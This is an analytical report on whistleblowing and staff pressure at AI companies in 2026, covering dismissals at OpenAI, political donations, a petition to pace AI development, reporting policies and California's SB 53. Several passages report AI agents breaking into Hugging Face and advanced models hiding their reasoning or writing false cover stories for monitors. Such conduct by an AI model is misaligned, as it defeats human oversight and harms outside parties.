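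An anonymous survey would be better, particularly if it also covered a competitor. Suppose that before the dismissals 60 per cent of safety staff at each company said they would discuss a problem with an outside evaluator if the rules allowed it, and that afterwards 40 per cent said so at OpenAI and 55 per cent at the competitor. OpenAI's share fell by 20 percentage points and the competitor's by 5, so the estimated effect of the dismissals is 15 points. The comparison removes changes that affected both companies, such as public alarm about AI.

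These figures are invented. In a real survey with 100 people in each of the four groups, chance alone could produce a difference of 15 points. Anyone starting the survey after the dismissals would also have to rely on people's memories of how free they used to feel.

### The letter from Congress

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

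Full answers to the first questions would settle much of the dispute, but the lawmakers could not compel OpenAI to answer, because a letter from individual members of Congress is not a subpoena. Casar had already criticised OpenAI's reply to an August letter about its security, calling it "insufficient" and saying the company had failed to release logs that the letter requested (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI answered the October letter by the deadline.

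### Ryan Beiermeister and the problem of disputed grounds

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in early 2026 over its dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. She had also warned that its safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress based on a Wall Street Journal report. KFGO reported that OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, and that she denied the allegation.

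In Beiermeister's case, the stated misconduct was unrelated to her warnings. An investigator could decide whether she had discriminated against the male colleague by questioning him and other witnesses, without forming a view about erotica on ChatGPT. For Korbak and Balesni, the alleged misconduct and the safety work were largely the same activity, so an investigator would have to decide at what point cooperation with outsiders became mishandling of information.

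Proving the misconduct would not fully settle either dispute, because an employer can have two reasons for dismissing someone. A manager who is tired of an employee's warnings may punish that employee for a breach they would overlook in a colleague. But raising a concern does not make someone who has broken a serious rule immune from dismissal. The best test is whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who did the same thing but had never warned about safety.

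The known cases are weak evidence of whether OpenAI applies its confidentiality rules evenly. OpenAI also dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 over alleged leaks, which suggests that it enforced those rules before the Hugging Face breach made its safety practices a public issue. But both worked on safety too. Journalists are also much more likely to report a safety researcher's dismissal than a salesperson's, so safety staff would probably make up most of the public cases even if OpenAI treated all staff the same.

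OpenAI's personnel records could provide a fairer comparison if they listed everyone who had mishandled sensitive information and what happened to each of them. But the House Democrats asked only about people dismissed for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. Even a complete answer would leave out employees who broke the same rules but had never criticised the company, and their treatment would be the most informative.

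## Staff pressure at OpenAI in 2026 over political spending and the pace of development

OpenAI's employees had some influence over their leaders, even on matters where they had no formal say, because the company could dismiss three researchers in a day but could not easily replace several hundred. In 2026 they used this influence to oppose political donations by the company's president, Greg Brockman, and 394 of them signed a petition about the pace of AI development. Brockman stopped donating, at least for the time being. The petition's effect is harder to judge, because OpenAI's leaders supported it.

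### Brockman's donations to Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It launched in August 2025 with backing from Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2025) reported that the network around it had $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that the PAC has campaigned against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or a halt to new data centres. The group says it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation.

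Brockman and his wife, Anna, were to give the super PAC $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They paid the first $25 million. In February 2026 the group told the New York Times that the rest would arrive by the end of March, but it had not arrived by the end of June, as Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

Brockman said he donated to the super PAC in a personal capacity, but some employees saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation. His personal giving was hard to separate from OpenAI's interests because the super PAC was fighting over laws that would bind the company. It spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. Bores narrowly lost, although groups that favour such rules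 spent more than $19 million supporting him. These figures come from Fearn (2026), *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

### The May meeting and the statement of 1 June

At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC Leading the Future. One of them described the meeting to Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

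On 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of the blog post *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), according to Lovely (2026) in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages. In the post, OpenAI said that it had never donated to a super PAC, that it did not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations, and that no outside political group spoke for it. Two researchers, Jason Wolfe and Shantanu Jain, welcomed the post under their own names, and Jain was pleased to have something to show congressional staff.

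OpenAI did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC Leading the Future. A spokesperson later told Transformer that Lehane had been consulted at the start but was no longer involved. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, calls the super PAC Lehane's "brainchild", a much stronger claim than anything OpenAI has admitted.

Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, a nonprofit that is funded by the super PAC Leading the Future and does not have to disclose its donors. On 3 May he told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. When asked later who did what, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with the super PAC's two leaders, Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made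 the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

Leamer may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman. Transformer published no record of a payment by the company, so the post's claim about money looks accurate. But if Leamer was right that the funders had a say, Brockman, OpenAI's president, could influence a group whose operations the company said it could not see. The post looks incomplete because it left out that possible influence and Lehane's advice, both of which employees who had spent weeks asking about the relationship would have wanted to know about.

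OpenAI also wrote in the post that political groups should not use astroturfing, or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous one. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous fake accounts on the social network X.

### Why Brockman stopped, and what he gave up

Ten days after the blog post, Brockman told staff on Slack he felt "terrible" that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction. He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and "have no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce the decision publicly, and outsiders learned of it only when the New York Times reported it on 30 September.

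According to Semafor's headline, employees forced Brockman to back down. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ* (2026), an Emirati newspaper report on the leaked messages, attributes this in its headline to fear that talented staff would leave for Anthropic. Brockman did not mention departures in the passage that the Times published, but the explanations are compatible, because if he worried that his politics were distracting staff, he also had good reason to worry that they might leave.

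The second payment was already late when employees confronted Lehane in May, so that meeting cannot explain why Brockman did not pay in the first quarter. He may have had doubts of his own, since he said in an interview that month that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. Staff pressure very probably explains why he told employees in June that he would not pay, but it is less certain that he would have paid without that pressure.

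His concession was also limited. He did not ask for the first $25 million back or renounce the super PAC's aims, and his wording, "at this time," left him free to donate later. The group could manage without more of his money because, according to Stan, it had received $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz.

Employees may have achieved more on OpenAI's own policy. Some had expressed disappointment that the company supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. Within weeks, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger Illinois bill. Build American AI later endorsed SB 315 too, and Leading the Future came out in favour of the RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor. If staff caused OpenAI's change, they influenced its position on legislation, which arguably matters more than one withheld donation. However, the public evidence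 that they caused it is mostly that the change came soon after they expressed disappointment.

Unlike Sutskever and the directors in 2023, the employees did not need to prove anything, because federal filings showed who had given the money and everyone could see what the super PAC did with it. Brockman could also grant their request without a board vote. There are no reports that OpenAI punished anyone for complaining.

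### The Guardrails Alliance donations

Some employees went further and donated to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that technology workers and unions set up to counter the industry's spending (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). By mid-July, seven current OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on limiting AI's harms to society, gave $200,000 of that. Three colleagues, including Wolfe, gave $5,000 each. The total is therefore poor evidence of how widely staff shared the objection, though it shows how strongly one of them felt. Cerón Uribe, who gave another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores, told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

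Other donations suggest that the feeling was broader. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates, Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the workers' donations aligned with the politics of Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, and went against those of OpenAI's president.

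The Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had caused Brockman's reversal. The donations are very unlikely to have caused it, because the group's launch made the news on 19 June, about a week after his Slack message, and the donations became public in July. They may have made it harder for him to change his mind again.

The Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, while Leading the Future's main super PAC, on the other side, had raised $75.8 million, roughly 100 times as much. Sneha Revanur, who founded the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that the donations carried weight because the donors could see the risks first-hand in their jobs. She also thought the donations showed that OpenAI's staff felt able to oppose their leaders openly. Donating is a relatively safe way to do so, since California law forbids employers from using the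 threat of dismissal to control their employees' politics, and a donor reveals no company secrets.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number of signatories later rose to 1,171. Korbak and colleagues, in their letter after their dismissal, said 394 of them worked at OpenAI, about a third of the total.

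The signatories wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said society might need to buy time, but that each company and country was under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

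The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and they demanded nothing of their employers. Some wanted more, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since become chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines. He wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start voluntarily designing ways to pace AI before the government got involved.

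Addressing the government makes sense if the signatories were right about competition. If OpenAI's staff had forced the company to slow down by threatening to leave, a competitor could have carried on, perhaps with some of the same people, and the overall pace might hardly have changed. Employees can much more easily press their managers to give up something the company can do without, such as a donation, than to make a concession that would help its competitors.

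The petition was also an unusual protest because so many bosses signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A junior employee risked little by signing alongside them. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the petition, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman said in a podcast interview published the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

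In August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of the model's potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers.

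The breach explains the delay better than the petition does. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the Hugging Face incident had started a wider change in how AI companies thought about scaling up safely. The breach probably also persuaded some people to sign. Anthropic's conduct is another reason to doubt that the petition caused the delay. Its chief executive had signed and the company had endorsed the text, yet in mid-August it said its most capable models would need no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. This was consistent with the petition, which committed nobody to a pause.

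### Doubts about the strongest unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

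Part of the worry was about monitoring, because the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people checking it. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another debate was over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees felt their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

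An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic also pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

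Anthropic is right about internal use, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had not released. Keeping a model inside the company would also mean fewer outsiders could test it, so employees would often be the only people who could notice a danger and report it.

More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and their agreement across two competing companies makes it more believable. But the sources are anonymous, some of those who described the debate work outside the two companies, and outsiders don't know how many employees "many" means. The report also contains no single demand that management could grant or refuse. The dispute was about whether executives would act on what they said, and the sources mostly did not accuse them of hiding the danger. Altman had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development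 across the industry, and Anthropic's head of alignment had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

### Where the power comes from, and its limits

Few people know how to build the most advanced models, and competitors are eager to hire them. When one leaves, the company loses their work and a rival may gain it. Employees' threat to leave is strongest when a rival offers what they want. In the dispute over Leading the Future, staff who disliked Brockman's politics could move to Anthropic, whose politics many of them preferred. Moving there would not help an OpenAI researcher who thinks frontier models are too dangerous to train, because Anthropic is training them too and its own staff have the same doubts.

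Employees who resign also can no longer use the threat of resigning to influence management. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) noted a run of departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams by August. Each departure may have worried management, but the people who left could no longer object in a meeting or on Slack. Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher who resigned in protest in early September said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right, persuading senior colleagues is not enough to stop a company from building.

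Shareholdings discourage staff from both leaving and complaining. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for stock market listings of potentially record size, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In a hypothetical case, a researcher might own $3 million in vested shares and expect another $2 million to vest over two years. Resigning would forfeit the $2 million, unless a new employer replaced it. Staying and joining a public campaign that cut the company's value by 10 per cent would reduce the total by $500,000. A listing can eventually weaken this deterrent, because staff who can sell vested shares on an exchange no longer need the company to arrange a sale.

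Fear of dismissal also limits staff pressure, particularly since OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers in October. Numbers protect staff who sign a petition with hundreds of colleagues, but they give less protection to the few who organise it or who know enough to make a specific accusation.

Staff can also threaten to leave to protect a leader, as most of OpenAI's employees did in 2023 when they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Although employees can judge a political donation for themselves, they are poorly placed to judge whether a chief executive has misled the board, and their threat to leave is just as powerful when they are wrong.

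Staff may not keep this power. If AI companies automate much of their research, as the petition's signatories expected, they will need fewer of the employees who can now threaten to walk out.

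## Reporting channels at Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and other developers

An employee who objects alone needs someone to take the report seriously. Two well-known cases outside OpenAI involved such employees. Shane Jones complained about a Microsoft image generator in 2023 and 2024, and Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Both cases came before any major AI company had published a whistleblowing policy.

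### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Jones, a software engineering manager who had worked at Microsoft for six years, began red-teaming Copilot Designer in November 2023, looking for ways to make it produce harmful results. The tool used an OpenAI model to turn written prompts into pictures.

The Microsoft engineer found that the image generator sometimes added harmful content that nobody had requested. Given the prompt "car accident", it tended to include a sexually objectified woman in some of the pictures, according to a letter quoted in ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. Windows Central reported that other pictures showed demons about to eat an infant, and Darth Vader beside mutilated children. CNBC tried the tool and got similar images. Journalists could check his warning this way because, unlike most warnings from inside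 AI companies, it didn't depend on confidential information.

Jones took his findings to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and to executives in charge of the tool, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). He repeatedly asked the company to withdraw the tool until it was safer, or at least to change its age rating on smartphones. He told CNBC that Microsoft did not address his concerns and later asked him to take down an open letter he had published about them. Microsoft said it appreciated his testing and had recommended its internal reporting channels, though by his account he had already gone to the office responsible for such problems.

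On 6 March 2024 Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He asked the directors for an independent investigation and criticised Microsoft for marketing the tool as safe, including for children, despite risks it knew about. Fortune (2024) reported that the FTC confirmed receiving his letter but declined to comment further. Jones had also met Senate staff in February.

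Within days, CNBC reported that Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts, although "car accident" still produced violent pictures. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, Microsoft never withdrew the tool but has since updated some of its safety features. Neither the board nor the FTC is known to have opened an investigation. Jones got some of the repairs he wanted, but not the withdrawal or the investigation. The first repairs visible to outsiders came after the publicity.

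Jones also seems to have kept his job. AIWI examined six named whistleblowers at technology companies and found that one still worked for the company concerned. This must be Jones, because the other five had left.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020, when Google was building large language models, the technology that later powered ChatGPT, she wrote a paper about their risks with colleagues and outside academics. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that ever-larger models would consume a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text, and produce fluent writing that people could mistake for understanding.

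Both sides agree that Google asked her to withdraw the paper. Jeff Dean, the company's head of AI research, told staff that she had shared it only a day before the deadline, although internal review required two weeks, according to AI News (2021). He also said it "ignored too much relevant research", as DatacenterDynamics reported. A group of her colleagues answered that Google's approval process had initially cleared the paper, according to Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*. Dean acknowledged that someone had approved it before the reviewers gave their feedback, so the two accounts are compatible. The dispute was over whether Google could fairly reverse that approval.

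Gebru set conditions for staying and told Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, that she would leave after a transition period if Google would not address her concerns, according to Fortune (2020). Dean said Gebru had asked for the identity of everyone who had given feedback on the paper. Gebru also wrote to an internal email list for women and their allies, accusing Google of claiming to support diversity without acting on it.

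Kacholia replied that Google could not meet Gebru's conditions and accepted her resignation. According to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, Kacholia added that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects" because Gebru's message to the list was inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Google immediately cut off Gebru's access to its systems. Dean described this as a resignation, but Gebru wrote, "I hadn't resigned".

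Her description is closer to what happened. She had offered to leave later if Google refused her conditions, but Google ended her employment at once, citing an email she had written to colleagues. Google can fairly reply that she had herself raised the possibility of leaving, and that it did not have to accept her terms. But the email was partly a complaint about how the company treated women, which makes her immediate removal look like retaliation, even if the disagreement over the paper was an ordinary academic dispute.

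More than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest by the time MIT Technology Review (2020) described the paper two days later. According to AIWI, the letter eventually had 7,000 signatures, including those of outsiders, and members of Congress made a formal inquiry. In February 2021 Google finished an internal investigation but did not publish its findings. It promised to change how it reviewed research and handled sensitive departures, and to consider diversity when it assessed senior executives. It also combined its responsible AI work under one executive, Marian Croak.

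That same week, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, co-leader of the Ethical AI team, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. As in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026, the alleged breach of confidentiality was closely connected to the employee's criticism. Gebru and her co-authors published the paper in March 2021, and she later founded her own research institute. The new rules may have made Google's review process clearer, but they did not give researchers a right to publish findings the company disliked.

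More recent disputes at Google have been about what customers do with its AI. A former Google DeepMind engineer told a British employment tribunal that the company had unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, another former employee describes resigning in 2026 because Google's contract restrictions were even weaker than OpenAI's. The author warns that readers cannot verify the essay's descriptions of private conversations.

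### What the written policies provide

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic published part of its own in December 2025. AIWI had campaigned for companies to release their policies. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded by sending the group a cease-and-desist letter.

The fullest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. It assesses nine developers on evidence collected up to June 2026. The answers for xAI date from late 2025 and appear in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

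| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Only the part on breaches of its safety policy | Yes | No, but Google's code of conduct describes the channels | No, but its code of conduct has a summary | No |
| Who may report? | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers and research partners | Staff, contractors and others who provide services | Same groups as Anthropic | Same groups as Anthropic | Unclear |
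| On what? | Breaches of its safety policy; a private policy covers the law and other company rules | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Lawbreaking, safety concerns and misleading claims about AI | Same subjects as Google DeepMind | Lawbreaking |
| To whom? | An executive responsible for the safety policy, among others | Managers, human resources, lawyers, the compliance team or a hotline | Several internal channels | A hotline and other internal channels | Managers, human resources or lawyers |
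| Anonymously? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under planned rules for AI risks | Yes, but with no stated technical protection |
| Who investigates the chief executive? | No separate route in the public policy | No named investigator; the compliance team may notify directors | A separate route, judging by the institute's score, but no public details | No separate route that the institute could find | Unclear |
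| Does the company report how often staff use it? | No | No | No | No | No |

All five companies told the institute that their investigators could examine senior managers without management's prior approval. Outsiders cannot check this at Google, Meta or xAI, and OpenAI's answers are a reason for caution. OpenAI said that when internal channels failed, it broadly protected people who went to outsiders, a category that included journalists in the survey. But its published policy protects reports to government bodies, though an appendix for the European Union adds that the law there may protect disclosures to the media in limited circumstances.

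#### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's current policy (2026) treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. If someone reports misconduct, the company aims to reply within two business days, collect documents, interview those involved and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team and relevant experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can take the matter to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI says this is "not considered a formal investigation".

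If the two employees who warned executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face breach had used this channel, the compliance team could have passed their warning to directors, or closed the matter because the appropriate executives had already made a decision. If the employees had instead accused someone of intentionally breaking a safety policy, that would have counted as a report of misconduct, and OpenAI would have had to investigate it more thoroughly.

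The rules are least clear for complaints about the chief executive. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a case and may tell the board's Audit Committee about serious allegations. But its investigators normally agree the outcome with "the appropriate manager", and the chief executive reports only to the board.

The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the lack of a separate process for them as a gap. AIWI's view fits the policy better, because someone in Sutskever's position would still have no written assurance that the chief executive would be kept out of the inquiry.

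AIWI nevertheless called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. OpenAI had expanded it from three pages to 13 and wholly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy still gave employees no way to appeal a result they disagreed with.

#### How much the scores are worth

The institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of its whistleblowing system. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The differences among the top three are too small to matter, especially because some individual scores are doubtful. For example, OpenAI scored zero for letting investigators exchange messages with anonymous reporters, although its policy describes such a system. The institute also gave a zero wherever it had no information, so xAI's low average partly reflects how little the company discloses.

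A company can have a good policy and still treat its critics harshly. Meta pursued Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, over her memoir about the company, saying she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling forbade her to promote the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her case is not about AI safety, but it gives Meta employees with safety concerns good reason to read the same clause carefully.

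Meta told the institute that it was developing rules for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. These reports would all eventually go to its internal governance function, its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. Meta would need another route for complaints about either of those officers.

### Anthropic's route for breaches of its safety policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company will test its models and what safeguards it will apply as they become more dangerous. An early version committed the company to letting staff report breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes this as one of three internal channels, along with an emergency system for harmful uses of its products and a forum where staff can suggest safety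 improvements.

Anthropic employees can report anonymously through a website run by another company. The site is open to the public, so they can use a personal device or make a report after leaving Anthropic. It gives each person a password they can use to return and add information or answer questions. This lets investigators ask for details without learning who made the report.

Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in February 2026 and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is useful because an employee who is unsure what the policy requires may hesitate to accuse a colleague of breaking it.

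The route covers only breaches of Anthropic's safety policy, which is why AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the published document partial. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has no breach to report if the model has passed every test that Anthropic requires. The same problem arises if Anthropic loosens the policy. AIWI criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause development in the 2026 version, and an employee could not report the company for failing to keep a promise it had withdrawn. Anthropic says it has a broader internal whistleblowing policy, but outsiders cannot read it.

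The published policy also received no marks on deadlines for acknowledging reports or giving feedback, a right of appeal, or a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Anthropic's directors, most of whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects, could still investigate the chief executive if a complaint reached them.

Anthropic has not disclosed how many reports staff have made through its reporting channel, how many it upheld or what it changed as a result. The channel is among the better designed ones, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it has ever stopped a breach.

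### Why a quiet company is hard to judge

The institute found no whistleblowing disputes on the public record at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai or at the French company Mistral. It also found almost nothing about how their staff could report a concern, so the lack of known disputes is weak evidence that these companies handle concerns well.

Anthropic has had few public disputes too, and the institute knew of no whistleblowing or retaliation case there between mid-2025 and its 2026 assessment. Good reporting channels may partly explain this. Its leaders also discuss the dangers of AI openly, which leaves employees with less to expose. But staff may be keeping quiet to protect their shares or their colleagues, and reporters have had more reason to look for disputes at OpenAI since its 2023 crisis. Some former Anthropic staff may also have been bound by non-disparagement clauses in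 their severance agreements, which the company publicly gave up in July 2024.

Anonymous leaks give a different picture from named cases. AIWI identified 16 occasions between March 2025 and February 2026 when insiders at technology companies or in government raised concerns about AI through journalists. Six involved OpenAI and five xAI. In one, more than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that its chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. AIWI chose cases that had already reached the press, so its count does not correct for uneven press attention, but the cases do show that many staff can be worried at a company with few named whistleblowers.

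Suppose employees at each of two companies notice 40 safety problems in a year. At one company, they report all 40, and managers fix them. At the other, they report none because they expect to be punished. Neither company appears in the newspapers, but the first would have 40 internal reports on record and the second would have none.

Companies could publish the number of whistleblowing reports they receive, the share that were anonymous, the results, and how many whistleblowers later left. AIWI's *AI Companies* warns that a low number of reports is not necessarily good. It cites a 2024 study in which 54 per cent of about 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft among the large companies that are open about their internal whistleblowing systems. All nine AI developers the institute assessed scored zero for measuring how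 well their whistleblowing systems worked.

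## California's SB 53 and the other whistleblower laws

Whistleblower laws protect employees even if a company changes its own whistleblowing policy, which it can do at any time. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has forbidden AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report certain dangers, even if the danger breaks no other law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The law, available in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is narrower than its reputation suggests.

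### Who can report, and what

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties.

The main whistleblower section protects only covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four such incidents:

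- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death, injury or damage to property
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

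It is unclear how many employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, suggests that a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because they help protect the model weights. A narrow reading might include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

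A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's rules. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety if it stems from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

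These conditions exclude some very serious harms. A researcher who expected a chatbot's bad advice to contribute to 200 suicides over a year could not report this as a catastrophic risk, because the deaths would occur in separate incidents. An engineer who expected criminals to use a model to attack hospitals would have a similar problem, because people would be directing the attacks. The definition also leaves out risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

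The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a danger or a violation. SB 53 does not define this phrase, which also appears in California's general whistleblower statute. Under that statute, courts ask whether the employee sincerely held the belief and whether it was reasonable given what they knew, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still meet the standard. LawAI considers the standard friendly to whistleblowers but worries that the threshold for a catastrophe will deter people from reporting, since nobody can confidently predict whether a new kind of accident would kill 49 people or 51.

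### Where a report can go

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to any of these recipients:

1. California's attorney general, including through the office's whistleblower hotline
2. a federal authority
3. a person with authority over the employee
4. another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators or the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency to which developers must report critical safety incidents. However, the general statute protects employees who report lawbreaking to any government agency.

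The list also leaves out directors, the natural audience for a complaint about a chief executive. An officer who wrote to the board would have a good argument that its members qualified, because a board has authority over senior officers. A researcher several levels down who wrote to one director would have a weaker argument, because a single director usually has no power to give anyone orders.

A protected report may still achieve little. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Nolan reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had since opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

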